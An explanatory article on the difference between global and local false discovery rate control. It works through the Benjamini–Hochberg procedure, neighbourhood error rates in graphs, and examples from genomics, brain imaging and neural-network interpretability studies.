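# Global and local control of the false discovery rate, and what they mean for interpretability reports

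## What does a false discovery rate of 0.1 promise?

The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of false findings among all the findings of a study that tests many hypotheses. *Controlling the False Discovery Rate* (Benjamini and Hochberg, 1995) proposed it as a target and gave a simple procedure for meeting it. Geneticists now routinely use that procedure when comparing tens of thousands of genes between two groups of people. Three popular software packages for such comparisons, DESeq2, edgeR and limma, apply it by default, according to *Beware of counter-intuitive levels of false discoveries in datasets with strong intra-correlations* (Kanduri, Mamica and colleagues, 2025). Interpretability researchers face a similar problem when they check thousands of a neural network's internal units for a link to some behaviour.

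Most FDR methods provide global control, which bounds the error rate of the complete list of findings. A reader often cares about only part of the list, such as the findings on one disease or one behaviour of a model. Bounding the errors within that part requires local control, which global control does not guarantee.

### Findings and false findings

A null hypothesis, or null, is the statement that there is no effect or association, for example that a certain gene is equally active in patients and healthy people. A test of the null yields a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null is true. Researchers make a finding, or discovery, when they reject a null, and the finding is false if the null is true. The hypothesis family is the set of hypotheses over which researchers compute an error rate.

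A single test with a cutoff of 0.05 has a 5 per cent chance of a false finding when its null is true. A thousand such tests, all of true nulls, produce about fifty false findings. The traditional remedy is to control the family-wise error rate, the chance of even one false finding among all the tests. The Bonferroni correction does this by dividing the cutoff by the number of tests. With a thousand tests, a p-value must then fall below 0.00005, so many real effects are missed.

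Benjamini and Hochberg thought this was stricter than many studies need. A company that screens chemicals for possible drugs can accept some ineffective candidates, as long as they don't overwhelm the next round of testing. Benjamini and Hochberg therefore measured errors as a proportion of the findings. Let R be the number of findings and V the number of false ones. The false discovery proportion (FDP) is V/R, or zero if there are no findings, and the FDR is the expected value of the FDP.

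A procedure that regularly reports 100 findings, about 10 of them false, has an FDR near 0.1 and a family-wise error rate near 1. The two rates are equal when every null is true. Any finding is then false, so the FDP is 1 if there are any findings and 0 if there are none, and its average is the chance of finding anything.

### The procedure on ten p-values

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure (BH) sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With m hypotheses and a target FDR of q, the threshold for the p-value at rank i is q × i/m. BH finds the largest rank at which the p-value is at or below its threshold, and counts that hypothesis and every hypothesis ranked before it as findings. With ten hypotheses and a target of 0.1, the thresholds are 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 0.10.

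| Rank | p-value | Threshold | At or below threshold? | 10 × p-value ÷ rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 | yes | 0.010 |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.02 | yes | 0.040 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.03 | yes | 0.040 |
| 4 | 0.035 | 0.04 | yes | 0.088 |
| 5 | 0.045 | 0.05 | yes | 0.090 |
| 6 | 0.20 | 0.06 | no | 0.333 |
| 7 | 0.35 | 0.07 | no | 0.500 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.08 | no | 0.625 |
| 9 | 0.70 | 0.09 | no | 0.778 |
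| 10 | 0.90 | 0.10 | no | 0.900 |

Rank 5 is the last to pass, so the first five hypotheses are findings, even if an earlier one misses its own threshold. For example, if the fourth p-value had been 0.042, it would have missed its threshold of 0.04 but still counted, because the fifth passes.

The threshold rises with the rank because the procedure limits the expected share of findings that are false, so a longer list can contain more false findings. Suppose the cutoff is 0.05. At most ten nulls are true, and each has a 5 per cent chance of a p-value that low, so we expect at most 0.5 false findings. Five p-values lie below the cutoff, so the estimated share is 0.5/5, or 0.1. Raising the cutoff to 0.20 to include the sixth hypothesis gives an estimate of two false findings out of six, or about 0.33. Benjamini and Hochberg showed that their procedure is equivalent to choosing the largest cutoff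 at which this estimate stays within the target. Bonferroni at the same level of 0.1 uses a fixed cutoff of 0.01 and keeps only two findings.

Benjamini and Hochberg's example was a trial by Neuhaus and colleagues, who compared two clot-dissolving treatments in 421 heart-attack patients. Neuhaus and colleagues highlighted lower mortality, with a p-value of 0.0095, but mortality was one of fifteen comparisons of patient outcomes after treatment. At a level of 0.05, Bonferroni leaves three findings, excluding mortality. BH at the same level leaves four, including mortality, because 0.0095 is below the fourth threshold of 0.013.

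### Limits of the promise

Benjamini and Hochberg proved that, for independent tests, BH keeps the FDR at or below q × m₀/m, where m₀ is the number of true nulls. If five of the ten nulls above are true, the bound is 0.05. The FDR is the average FDP over repetitions of the whole study, each with new data and a new list of findings. This list has five findings, so its FDP can be 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1, but not 0.1. No procedure that sometimes reports findings can keep the FDP low in every study, because when all nulls are true, a single finding makes it 1.

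When tests are correlated, the FDP can vary very widely around its average. Kanduri and colleagues ran BH at 0.05 on simulated DNA-methylation data and on real data with shuffled group labels, so that every null was true. More than 95 per cent of the data sets gave no findings, as the guarantee requires, but in some of the rest BH returned thousands of false findings, up to a fifth of everything tested. The problem was worse in data on metabolites, which are more strongly correlated. About 96 per cent of those data sets gave no findings, but in the others BH could report as many as 85 per cent of the features as findings. When features are correlated, an analyst therefore can't conclude from seeing hundreds of findings that at least some are true.

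Those data sets contained no real effects, so the FDP in each was either 0 or 1. In *Why the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure tolerates correlated noise, and when it does not*, Sun (2026) simulated the more usual mixture of real and null effects, with 10,000 tests of which 90% had true nulls. At a target of 0.1, the average FDP was about 0.09 with or without correlation. Its standard deviation across data sets was about 0.01 for independent tests and about 0.05 when the typical (root-mean-square) correlation was 0.1. With that much correlation, an FDP of 0.14 is not unusual, since it is only about one standard deviation above the average.

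The reason is a short piece of algebra. Write τ for the p-value cutoff that BH arrives at, which equals qR/m, and G for the share of true nulls whose p-values fall at or below it. Then V = m₀G and R = mτ/q, so

FDP = q × (m₀/m) × (G/τ).

We expect 5 per cent of the true nulls to have p-values below a cutoff of 0.05. If correlated noise puts 10 per cent of them below it in a particular data set, the FDP is double its intended value, and the list of discoveries may show no sign of this.

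The guarantee also applies to the family of hypotheses as a whole, so it matters which hypotheses it includes. Adding ten hypotheses with p-values above 0.1 to the table halves every threshold. The p-values of 0.035 and 0.045 then no longer pass, and three findings remain, although the evidence for the two that dropped out has not changed. Efron (2008), in *Simultaneous Inference*, warned that combining all available tests can hide strong cases in one group and promote weak ones in another. The bound is also not guaranteed for each part of the list, since many true findings in one part can offset many false ones elsewhere.

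BH's guarantee doesn't require independent tests. In *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing under Dependency*, Benjamini and Yekutieli (2001) proved that it also holds under positive regression dependence, which means roughly that when the test statistic for a true null is higher, the other statistics don't tend to be lower. For arbitrary dependence, they gave a correction that divides the target by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m. Analysts avoid this correction because it is so strict: for ten tests, the divisor is 2.93, which lowers the working level from 0.1 to 0.034, and only the p-value of 0.001 remains significant.

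Correlated two-sided tests are a common case that falls between these results. A two-sided test counts a large deviation in either direction, so the usual proof fails even when all correlations are positive. *The Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure Can Fail to Control the FDR* (Dobriban, 2026) gives a design whose FDR exceeds 0.0104 at a target of 0.01. This disproved what statisticians had believed for about twenty years, that BH controls the FDR at its target level for these tests, at least when the statistics are normally distributed. The language model GPT-5.6 Pro found the proof in about 90 minutes, and Dobriban checked it.

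An excess of 4 per cent is small, but some designs produce a larger one. Lei (2026), in *How Much Can Gaussian Dependence Inflate the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure's FDR?*, showed that at a target of 0.1 the worst-case FDR is at least 0.121 for two-sided tests and 0.152 for one-sided tests. Wei (2026), in *Uniform FDR consistency of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure under Gaussian dependence*, proved an upper bound that holds for any number of normally distributed tests with any correlation. For two-sided tests at a target of 0.1, that bound is 0.63, which is too high to be useful. Guaranteeing an FDR of at most 0.1 with this bound would require running BH at a target of about 0.0075. The bad designs are extreme, with real effects that shift against the noise in the true nulls, and Sun's results suggest that ordinary weak correlation barely changes the average FDP. For most data, the wide spread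 of the FDP is probably a bigger concern.

Invalid p-values can do far more damage. A p-value is valid if, when the null is true, it is 0.05 or less at most 5 per cent of the time, and likewise for every other cutoff. Efron reanalysed brain scans of six dyslexic and six other children, with one test at each of 15,443 locations. The tests gave z-values, which should follow the standard normal distribution where the null is true. BH at 0.1 selected the 198 locations with a z-value of at least 3.02. Most of them lay in a band of the brain where all the z-values were shifted upward, not only the largest, perhaps because of a bias in the scanner.

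Efron estimated that the z-values of true nulls in that band had a mean of 0.65 and a standard deviation of 1.44, whereas the standard test assumes 0 and 1. By that estimate, about 5 per cent of true nulls would reach 3.02, roughly forty times the share expected under the standard null. A separate analysis of the band using the estimated null gave no findings.

### The q-value and three meanings of "local"

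Software often reports a q-value beside each finding. This is the smallest positive FDR at which that hypothesis would be declared a finding, where the positive FDR is the expected FDP over repetitions of the study that yield at least one finding. The lowest figure in the table's last column, from a finding's rank onwards, is a cautious estimate of its q-value, because the calculation treats all ten nulls as true. *Local Graph Estimation with Pathwise False Discovery Control* (Melikechi, Dunson and colleagues, 2025) explains that if the tests are independent and every hypothesis has the same prior chance of being null, the q-value is also the probability that a hypothesis with evidence at least this strong is null.

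The fifth finding's estimated q-value of 0.09 describes all five findings together, since each is at least as strong as the fifth. It doesn't mean that the fifth finding has a 9 per cent chance of being false, because the stronger findings bring the average down. Ten true nulls would produce, on average, 0.12 p-values at or below 0.012 and 0.45 at or below 0.045. Only the fourth and fifth findings fall between those thresholds, so the difference of 0.33 gives each about a one in six chance of being false.

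Efron's local false discovery rate, or local fdr, takes this narrowing to its limit. It is the probability that one hypothesis is null given its own test statistic z:

fdr(z) = p₀ f₀(z) / f(z).

Here p₀ is the proportion of true nulls, f₀ is the density of the test statistic when the null is true, and f is its density across all hypotheses. "Local" refers to a particular value of the test statistic, so two hypotheses with the same z get the same local fdr, even if they concern genes on different chromosomes or one gene is of much greater interest.

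Local control, the subject here, concerns how many findings are false within a subset of the hypotheses, such as those about one gene or one behaviour. In machine learning, "local" can also describe a variable's relevance within a region of input space. For example, a model that prices loans might use an applicant's age only if the applicant is under 25, which makes age locally relevant for young applicants. That claim could be a single hypothesis in a family of thousands, and it has no bearing on how errors are distributed over the family.

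### Neighbourhoods in a graph

To speak of findings "around" a variable one needs some notion of distance, and a graph can provide it. A conditional independence graph joins two variables by an edge when they carry information about each other that no other variable supplies. Melikechi and colleagues estimated such a graph around cancer incidence and mortality in 2,857 US counties. Counties with a larger share of black residents had higher cancer mortality, with a correlation of 0.228. After adjustment for poverty it was 0.053, while the correlation between poverty and mortality was still 0.38 after adjustment for the share of black residents. Their estimated graph has no edge between that share and mortality. (The remaining 0.053 is small, but its p-value is 0.005, so the absence of an edge is an estimate like any other.)

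A made-up graph with five such variables might look like this:

education — cancer mortality — poverty — share of black residents — air pollution

The radius is the largest number of edges allowed between a target variable and the variables in its neighbourhood. If the target is cancer mortality, a radius of 1 includes education and poverty. A radius of 2 adds the share of black residents, and a radius of 3 adds air pollution. Air pollution and mortality may well be correlated in this graph, but only through the variables between them.

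Five variables form ten pairs, and each pair has a null hypothesis that no edge exists. A study of this system therefore has a family of ten hypotheses, the same number as in the table. Its global FDP is the share of false edges among all the edges it reports. Its local FDP at radius 1 for mortality is the share of false edges among the reported edges that connect to mortality, of which there can be at most four.

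### Attributions, probes and latents

Studies of neural networks produce large families of tests just as easily. Feature attribution scores each input or internal feature by how much it contributes to an output. A study might score 2,000 words for their effect on a model's medical diagnoses and test, for each word, the null hypothesis that its average effect is zero.

A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property from a model's activations, the numbers its internal units produce as it processes an input. Testing fifty grammatical properties at each of forty layers takes 2,000 probes, and the null hypothesis for each is that it predicts no better than chance.

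A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that represents a model's activations using a few active units, called latents, from a large set. A study might compare the activity of 16,000 latents on honest and deceptive answers. The null hypothesis for each latent is that its average activity is the same on both kinds of answer.

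## How can a list that is 10 per cent false be wrong throughout one neighbourhood?

Suppose a study reports 100 findings, 10 of them false, and eight of the 100 concern one gene. All eight could be false. The other 92 findings would then include only two false ones, and the whole list would still be 10 per cent false.

### The global proportion as a weighted average

Split the list so that each finding belongs to exactly one neighbourhood. Neighbourhood k has Rₖ findings, of which Vₖ are false. Because R is the sum of all the Rₖ and V the sum of all the Vₖ,

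FDP = V/R = Σ (Rₖ/R) × (Vₖ/Rₖ).

The second factor is the local FDP. The global FDP is therefore the average of the local FDPs, with each neighbourhood weighted by its share of the findings. The gene's neighbourhood has a weight of 0.08 and an FDP of 1, so it contributes 0.08. The rest of the list has a weight of 0.92 and an FDP of 2/92, so it contributes the other 0.02. A neighbourhood with a weight of 0.08 can add at most 0.08 to the global FDP, even if all its findings are false.

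The same counts give an upper limit. A neighbourhood can't contain more false findings than the whole list does, so Vₖ is at most V, which equals FDP × R. Nor can it contain more false findings than findings. Dividing by Rₖ gives

local FDP ≤ the smaller of 1 and FDP × R/Rₖ.

Suppose 10 of the 100 findings in a list are false. The FDP in a neighbourhood is then at most 0.2 if it holds 50 findings, 0.5 if it holds 20, and 1 if it holds 10. A global FDP of 0.1 therefore does not limit the FDP in a neighbourhood that holds a tenth of the findings or fewer.

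An analyst cannot rely even on this bound, because it depends on the study's actual FDP, which nobody observes and which can exceed the target. If the FDP is 0.2, all the findings in a neighbourhood that contains 20 of the 100 could be false.

Bad luck alone would almost never put eight of the ten false findings in the same small group. If we drew eight findings at random from the 100, the chance that all were false would be about one in four billion. *Controlling False Discoveries During Interactive Data Exploration* (2016) proves that if a user selects important findings independently of their p-values, the FDR of the selection stays at the original level. The proof assumes that every subset of the findings is equally likely to be the false ones. A neighbourhood defined by subject matter can violate that assumption, even if the analyst names it before collecting any data, because real effects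 often cluster. For example, one gene may influence dozens of traits while another influences none.

Some common ways of shortening a list even favour the false findings. *Filtering the rejection set while preserving false discovery rate control* (Katsevich, Sabatti and Bogomolov, 2018) discusses studies that test a genetic variant against a tree of disease codes, where a broad code such as "vertebrae disorders" sits above specific ones such as "ankylosing spondylitis". To avoid repetition, analysts often keep only the most specific findings on each branch. If a variant has no link to a broad category, it has none to any disease in it, whereas a variant linked to the category may be linked to only one of its diseases. Null hypotheses are therefore more often true lower down the tree, where analysts keep findings. In the paper's toy example, filtering doubles the FDP from 1/6 to 1/3.

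The family-wise error rate doesn't have this problem, because if a list contains no false findings, no part of it does either. A 5 per cent limit on the chance of any false finding therefore also holds for every subset. Goeman and Solari (2014), in *Multiple hypothesis testing in genomics*, named this the subsetting property. Winkler, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *False Discovery Rate and Localizing Power*, prefer the term "localizing power", because brain researchers usually want to say where in an image an effect lies. They credit Finner and Roters (2001) with describing the difference between the two error rates, and note that the FDR within a subset can be much lower or much higher than the global FDR.

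### Two graphs with the same local errors

Melikechi and colleagues use two hypothetical estimated graphs to show that a local FDP can be higher or lower than the global one. In one graph 10 per cent of the edges are false, and in the other 90 per cent are. In both graphs, the local FDP at radius 1 is 0 around variable 1, 0.5 around variable 2 and 1 around variable 3.

Ten edges are enough to reproduce these figures. Let the estimated graph contain the path

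1 — 2 — 3

and suppose that the edge between 1 and 2 is real and the edge between 2 and 3 is false. Variable 1 has one edge, which is real. Variable 2 has one real edge and one false one, and variable 3 has only the false one. Now add eight edges among other variables. If all eight are real, one edge in ten is false, and if all eight are false, nine in ten are. The neighbourhoods of variables 1, 2 and 3 are identical in the two cases.

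Melikechi and colleagues conclude that a graph's global error rate is no reason to trust or distrust the part around a variable of interest. Nearly all of the second graph is false, but someone who cares only about variable 1 would be wrong to discard it.

Neighbourhoods in a graph overlap. For example, the edge between variables 2 and 3 belongs to the neighbourhoods of both. At radius 1, the weighted average of the local FDPs still equals the global FDP, because every edge counts twice, once at each end, which doubles both the number of false edges and the total. At larger radii, an edge near a well-connected variable falls into many more neighbourhoods than an edge at the margin of the graph, so the average can differ from the global FDP. The upper limit on a single local FDP holds at any radius, because it doesn't depend on how the rest of the list is divided.

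### A worked example with 2,000 tests

BH can produce a neighbourhood of mostly false findings even when the data are ordinary. For example, a study might run 2,000 tests, 200 of them about a variable of interest. Only two of those 200 tests concern real effects, compared with 400 of the other 1,800. At the BH cutoff, the chance that a test detects a real effect (its power) is 0.8 in both groups.

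That cutoff, τ, equals qR/m. We expect 0.8 × 402, or 321.6, true findings. Each of the 1,598 true nulls has a probability τ of passing, so we expect 1,598τ false findings. With q = 0.1 and m = 2,000,

2,000τ = 0.1 × (321.6 + 1,598τ),

which gives a cutoff of about 0.0175. The expected counts follow.

| | Neighbourhood | Elsewhere | All tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | 200 | 1,800 | 2,000 |
| Real effects | 2 | 400 | 402 |
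| True nulls | 198 | 1,400 | 1,598 |
| Expected true findings | 1.60 | 320.00 | 321.60 |
| Expected false findings | 3.46 | 24.47 | 27.93 |
| Share of findings that are false | 68% | 7% | 8% |

The list meets BH's 10 per cent target, since 8 per cent of its findings are false. (The figure is 8 because only 1,598 of the 2,000 nulls are true.) But about two-thirds of the findings on the variable of interest are false. With a cutoff of 0.0175, the 320 true findings elsewhere keep the false share of the whole list below 10 per cent. In the neighbourhood, three or four true nulls pass the same cutoff, and there are only two real effects.

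The 68 per cent is a ratio of expected counts. The average local FDP over repeated studies is a little lower, about 64 per cent if the tests are independent, because the neighbourhood has so few findings.

A reader who knows the cutoff and the number of tests behind any part of a list can roughly estimate how many findings to expect there by chance. Two hundred tests at a cutoff of 0.0175 would produce about 3.5 findings by chance, so five findings in that neighbourhood are weak evidence of a real effect. Most reports list the findings on a variable without stating how many tests involved it, which makes this estimate difficult.

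If we remove the two real effects from the neighbourhood and change nothing else, the cutoff falls only slightly, to 0.0174, and 8 per cent of the whole list is still false. The expected number of findings in the neighbourhood is 3.5, all false. If the tests are independent, about 97 per cent of such studies report at least one finding there. The local FDP is 1 in those studies, so the local FDR is 0.97. If BH were applied to these 200 tests alone, it would report a finding in at most 10 per cent of studies.

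Even that separate analysis would not protect someone who looks at a neighbourhood only when it contains a finding. In a neighbourhood without real effects, every finding is false, so this reader would always see an FDP of 1. *Adjusting for selection bias in testing multiple families of hypotheses* (2011) uses a family containing only true nulls to show that no method can keep the expected error rate low within each selected family for every selection rule and every pattern of true nulls.

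The local error changes sharply with the number of real effects in the neighbourhood. In the next table, that number varies, the other 1,800 tests stay the same, and the cutoff is recalculated each time.

| Real effects among the 200 tests | Expected findings | Expected false findings | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 100% |
| 2 | 5.1 | 3.5 | 68% |
| 10 | 11.4 | 3.4 | 30% |
| 20 | 19.3 | 3.3 | 17% |
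| 40 | 35.1 | 3.1 | 9% |
| 100 | 82.2 | 2.2 | 3% |

Across all six rows, the expected share of false findings in the whole list stays between 7.5 and 8 per cent. The number of false findings in the neighbourhood doesn't vary much either, but the number of true findings there does.

The subset can also be defined by the sign of the effect. Winkler and colleagues describe a hypothetical researcher who uses two-sided tests to check, at every point on the brain's surface, whether the thickness of the cortex is associated with a laboratory measure. With a target FDR of 0.01, the researcher finds some negative associations and wrongly concludes that only about 1 per cent of them are false. Suppose that the 2,000 tests above are two-sided and that all 402 real effects are positive. The 28 or so false findings fall about equally on the two sides. About 14 of the roughly 336 positive findings are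 then false, or 4 per cent, while all of the 14 or so negative findings are false.

### Efron's relation between local and combined rates

These examples follow a single rule. For any part A of a list that contains both true and false findings, simple rearrangement gives

V_A/R_A = (V/R) × (V_A/V) ÷ (R_A/R).

The local FDP in A equals the global FDP multiplied by A's share of the false findings and divided by A's share of all findings. The upper limit given earlier is the case in which A contains every false finding, so its share of them is 1.

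Efron proved the corresponding result for the local fdr. Let fdr(z) be its value when we ignore which class a case belongs to, and fdr_A(z) its value within class A. Then

fdr_A(z) = fdr(z) × P(A | null, z) / P(A | z).

The numerator is A's share of the null cases at that value of z, and the denominator is its share of all cases there. The proof takes three steps:

1. By definition, fdr_A(z)/fdr(z) = P(null | A, z) / P(null | z).
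2. The numerator, P(null | A, z), is P(null and A | z) divided by P(A | z).
3. Dividing P(null and A | z) by P(null | z) leaves P(A | null, z), which gives the result.

The relation also holds for all cases beyond a cutoff, not just those at one exact value of z, and the cutoff version suits a list of findings. In the example with two real effects in the neighbourhood, the neighbourhood holds 198 of the 1,598 true nulls (12.4 per cent) but only 5.06 of the 349.5 expected findings (1.4 per cent). The first share is about 8.6 times the second, and multiplying the combined rate of 8 per cent by this ratio gives the 68 per cent found by counting.

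The gap vanishes when A's share of the nulls beyond the cutoff equals its share of everything beyond the cutoff. To see what this requires, write the ratio of true to false findings in a neighbourhood as

(real effects ÷ true nulls) × (power ÷ chance that a true null passes the cutoff).

The share of false findings is the same inside and outside the neighbourhood if both factors are the same, which holds when the neighbourhood has the same proportion of real effects, the same power and the same null distribution as the other tests. In the example, the second factor is 0.8/0.0175, or about 46, in both places, but the first is 2/198 inside and 400/1,400 outside. This gives about 0.46 true findings per false one inside and 13 outside.

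A neighbourhood can have the same proportion of real effects as the rest of the tests and still have a higher share of false findings, if its effects are weaker or its null distribution is wider. Halving the power there from 0.8 to 0.4 would raise the local share of false findings from 68 to about 81 per cent, and so would doubling the chance that a true null passes. The second change is easy to miss because BH works with p-values that assume one null distribution. The shifted band in Efron's brain scans shows how far a region can depart from that distribution. Differences between a neighbourhood and the rest can also cancel, so that one with half the power but twice as many real effects per true null has the same local error rate as the rest.

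Efron's ratio is largest when class A contains no real effects. Every finding in A is then false and fdr_A(z) is 1, so the ratio is 1 divided by the combined rate, or 12.5 if that rate is 8 per cent. A stricter target, such as a global FDR of 0.01, lowers the combined rate and lets fewer false findings into a neighbourhood with no real effects, but any findings reported there are still all false.

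### Adding easy findings

The number of real effects elsewhere also matters, because it moves the cutoff for every test. Adding hypotheses with high p-values to a family tightens the thresholds, as adding ten of them to the table of ten p-values did, while adding hypotheses with very low p-values loosens them.

Take a neighbourhood of 200 true nulls and add k real effects so strong that their p-values are practically zero. BH at 0.1 settles on a cutoff where

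τ = 0.1 × (k + 200τ)/(k + 200), or τ = 0.1k/(k + 180).

| Easy findings added | Cutoff | Expected false findings among the 200 | Share of the whole list that is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.010 | 2.0 | 9% |
| 200 | 0.053 | 10.5 | 5% |
| 1,800 | 0.091 | 18.2 | 1% |

As the easy findings accumulate, the global error rate falls from 9 to 1 per cent, while the number of false findings in the neighbourhood rises ninefold. Ranking the three studies by global error rate would put them in the wrong order for this neighbourhood.

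At a target of 0.1, BH can produce at most 20 expected false findings in the neighbourhood of 200. The cutoff is qR/m, and R can't exceed m, so the cutoff never exceeds q. Each true null with a valid p-value therefore has at most a 10 per cent chance of passing, whatever else is in the family. Testing each hypothesis at 0.1 without correction would give the same expected number, 20, and BH comes close to it when the family includes 1,800 easy findings.

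A researcher could use this to get a weak result accepted. A p-value of 0.045 that ranks first among ten hypotheses misses its threshold of 0.01. If the researcher adds ten effects that everyone already knows are real, it ranks eleventh of twenty, where the threshold is 0.055, and it passes. The same thing can happen unintentionally when a study includes positive controls or tests many near-duplicates of one strong effect. The global guarantee still holds, because the added findings are true.

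### Real effects hidden by pooling

Pooling can also be too strict. Efron showed that the combined false discovery rate at a given cutoff is a weighted average of the rates in the separate classes, so the pooled cutoff lies between the cutoffs the classes would need on their own. It is too lenient for classes with few real effects and too strict for classes with many.

Running BH on the whole family can miss most of the real effects in a small class when nearly all the other tests are null. One of Efron's simulation designs has 5,000 tests, 50 of which belong to class A. Half of those 50 concern real effects, with z-values centred on 2.5, and the other 4,950 tests are all null. If we use expected counts and one-sided tests, BH at 0.1 on the whole family has a z-value threshold of about 3.9. Only about 8 per cent of the real effects reach it, so the analysis finds roughly two of the 25. When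 BH is run on class A alone, the threshold is only about 1.74, and the analysis finds about 19 of the 25, along with one false finding.

The difference is just as large for individual results. Among all 5,000 tests, we expect about 6.7 nulls and 7.7 real effects with a z-value of 3 or more, so a result in that range appears to have a 47 per cent chance of being false. But nearly all of those nulls lie outside class A. Within A, we expect only 0.03 nulls in that range, so the chance is about 0.4 per cent.

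Efron found the same pattern in data on 10,100 genes, which compared 17 normal cell lines with 33 that carried mutations in the gene p53. A pooled analysis at 0.1 found only one gene, BAX. Efron then looked at a set of 40 genes that p53 was already known to activate. Their z-values were higher than those of the other genes (p ≈ 0.000006). After Efron adjusted the combined rate with the relation above, six of the 40 genes had a local fdr below 0.1. The adjustment assumes that true nulls follow the same distribution inside and outside the set, because 40 genes are too few to estimate a separate one.

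## How large has the gap between global and local error been in real and simulated data?

In real data, nobody knows which findings are false, so researchers can find evidence suggesting a gap between global and local error but can't measure it. They can measure the gap in simulations because they decide which effects exist.

### Brain scans of twelve children

Efron reanalysed scans of dyslexic and other children from a study by Schwartzman, Dougherty and Taylor, who measured how fluid diffuses in the brain. He split the 15,443 locations into front and back halves of about the same size. A pooled BH analysis at level 0.1 gave 198 findings, only nine of them in the back half. Separate analyses of the two halves at the same level gave 281 findings in the front and none in the back.

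Pooling was too strict for the front half and too lenient for the back. Analyzing the front half separately lowered the z-value needed for a finding from 3.02 to 2.69. Counting the locations that reach 3.02 gives a rough measure of how much the halves differed. If every null hypothesis were true and the z-values followed the standard normal distribution, about one in 800 would do so, or 9.8 of the roughly 7,720 locations in each half. Efron also estimated the null distribution from the data, getting a mean of 0.06 and a standard deviation of 1.09 for the front half, and a mean of −0.29 and a standard deviation of 1.01 for the back. The table shows the expected counts under the standard normal and the estimated null distributions.

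| | Back half | Front half | Whole brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Findings in the pooled analysis | 9 | 189 | 198 |
| Expected by chance, standard null | 9.8 | 9.8 | 19.5 |
| Estimated share false | all | 5% | 10% |
| Expected by chance, estimated nulls | 4 | 25 | 29 |
| Estimated share false | 45% | 13% | 15% |
| Findings in separate analyses | 0 | 281 | |

With the standard null, chance accounts for all nine findings in the back half and for about one in twenty in the front. The gap is much smaller with the estimated nulls. Efron's relation between separate and combined rates likewise makes the front half's local fdr only about 6 per cent lower than the combined one for z-values of 3 or more. The front half has more large z-values, but its true nulls also lie further to the right, and the two effects nearly cancel.

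The nine findings in the back half could still be real despite the result of the separate analysis. BH leaves out a location when the evidence is too weak for the chosen error rate, which can easily happen with a real effect. Among 7,720 tests, the ninth-ranked location needs a z-value of about 3.7 to pass, and the first-ranked about 4.2. A real difference with a z-value of 3.3 would therefore pass in the pooled analysis and probably fail in the separate one.

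The back half may contain some real effects. Efron examined a slice of 82 locations near the back of the brain and found that high z-values were more common there than in the rest of the data (p = 0.001). That slice contains some of the large values visible in a plot of the whole data set, and if Efron chose it for that reason, the p-value overstates the evidence. Efron also acknowledges that the line between front and back was somewhat arbitrary. Neighbouring locations have correlated z-values, so nine findings may amount to far fewer independent pieces of evidence.

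In the front half, the problem is instead the band of upward-shifted z-values, where most of the 198 findings lay. When Efron estimated a null distribution for this band, no findings remained there. Under that null, about 98 of the band's 1,956 locations would reach a z-value of 3.02 by chance, which is about half the number of findings in the pooled list.

Scanner bias is one of two explanations that Efron gives for the shift. If it is correct, the findings in the band are probably false. If instead dyslexic children differ from the others throughout that part of the brain, the findings are true, but the locations with the largest z-values are no more special than their neighbours. The local FDP in the band could therefore be close to 1 or close to 0, and we can't tell which from the z-values alone.

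### Five simulated systems

Melikechi and colleagues simulated five systems of 200 variables, each with one target, and ran 100 trials of each. The target has four real links in the two sparse designs and 20 in the three dense ones. In the linear designs, the variables jointly follow a normal distribution. For the nonlinear designs, they replaced the target with noise plus a sum of terms exp(−x²/2), one for each variable x linked to the target. Each term is largest when x is at its average and falls equally on either side. They had in mind medical measurements for which high and low values are both harmful.

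They then applied five methods with a global target FDR of 0.1. All five assume normally distributed data and look for links among all 19,900 pairs of variables. Two of them, GFCL and GFCSL, are versions of a procedure from Liu (2013), in *Gaussian Graphical Model Estimation with False Discovery Rate Control*. It works in three steps:

1. Predict each variable from all the others with the lasso, a form of regression that sets many coefficients to zero.
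2. For each pair of variables, test whether the prediction errors are correlated, after correcting for the bias that the lasso introduces.
3. Choose the most lenient cutoff at which the number of findings expected by chance is at most a tenth of the number made, as BH does.

GFCSL uses the scaled lasso, a variant of the lasso, in its first step. The other three methods, BNWSL, DSGL and DSNWSL, also build on the lasso.

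The next table gives the local FDR around the target at radius 1 and radius 3. The last row shows Melikechi and colleagues' own method, pathwise feature selection, which works outwards from the target and stops following a path when too much uncertainty has accumulated along it.

| Method | Sparse linear, 100 samples | Sparse nonlinear, 100 samples | Dense linear, 100 samples | Dense linear, 500 samples | Dense nonlinear, 500 samples |
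|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BNWSL | 0.01, 0.02 | 0.04, 0.04 | 0.00, 0.00 | 0.06, 0.10 | 0.52, 0.07 |
| DSGL | 0.00, 0.00 | 0.03, 0.03 | 0.00, 0.00 | 0.01, 0.02 | 0.13, 0.01 |
| DSNWSL | 0.01, 0.01 | 0.07, 0.06 | 0.02, 0.03 | 0.01, 0.04 | 0.33, 0.02 |
| GFCL | 0.38, 0.36 | 0.23, 0.20 | 0.07, 0.12 | 0.05, 0.09 | 0.47, 0.06 |
| GFCSL | 0.09, 0.13 | 0.17, 0.15 | 0.13, 0.20 | 0.06, 0.10 | 0.54, 0.07 |
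| Pathwise selection | 0.16, 0.07 | 0.19, 0.23 | 0.19, 0.18 | 0.12, 0.09 | 0.11, 0.14 |

For the five global methods, the local FDR at radius 1 exceeded 0.1 in nine of the 25 cases. Five of those nine came from the dense nonlinear design.

### Links that linear tests can't detect

In the nonlinear designs, the target is as likely to fall as to rise when one of its neighbours increases. Its correlation with every other variable is exactly zero, so a linear test can't detect any of its real links. The same tests work well on the rest of the graph, where the relationships are linear, and the many true findings there loosen the cutoff. Some of the target's 199 possible links then pass it by chance.

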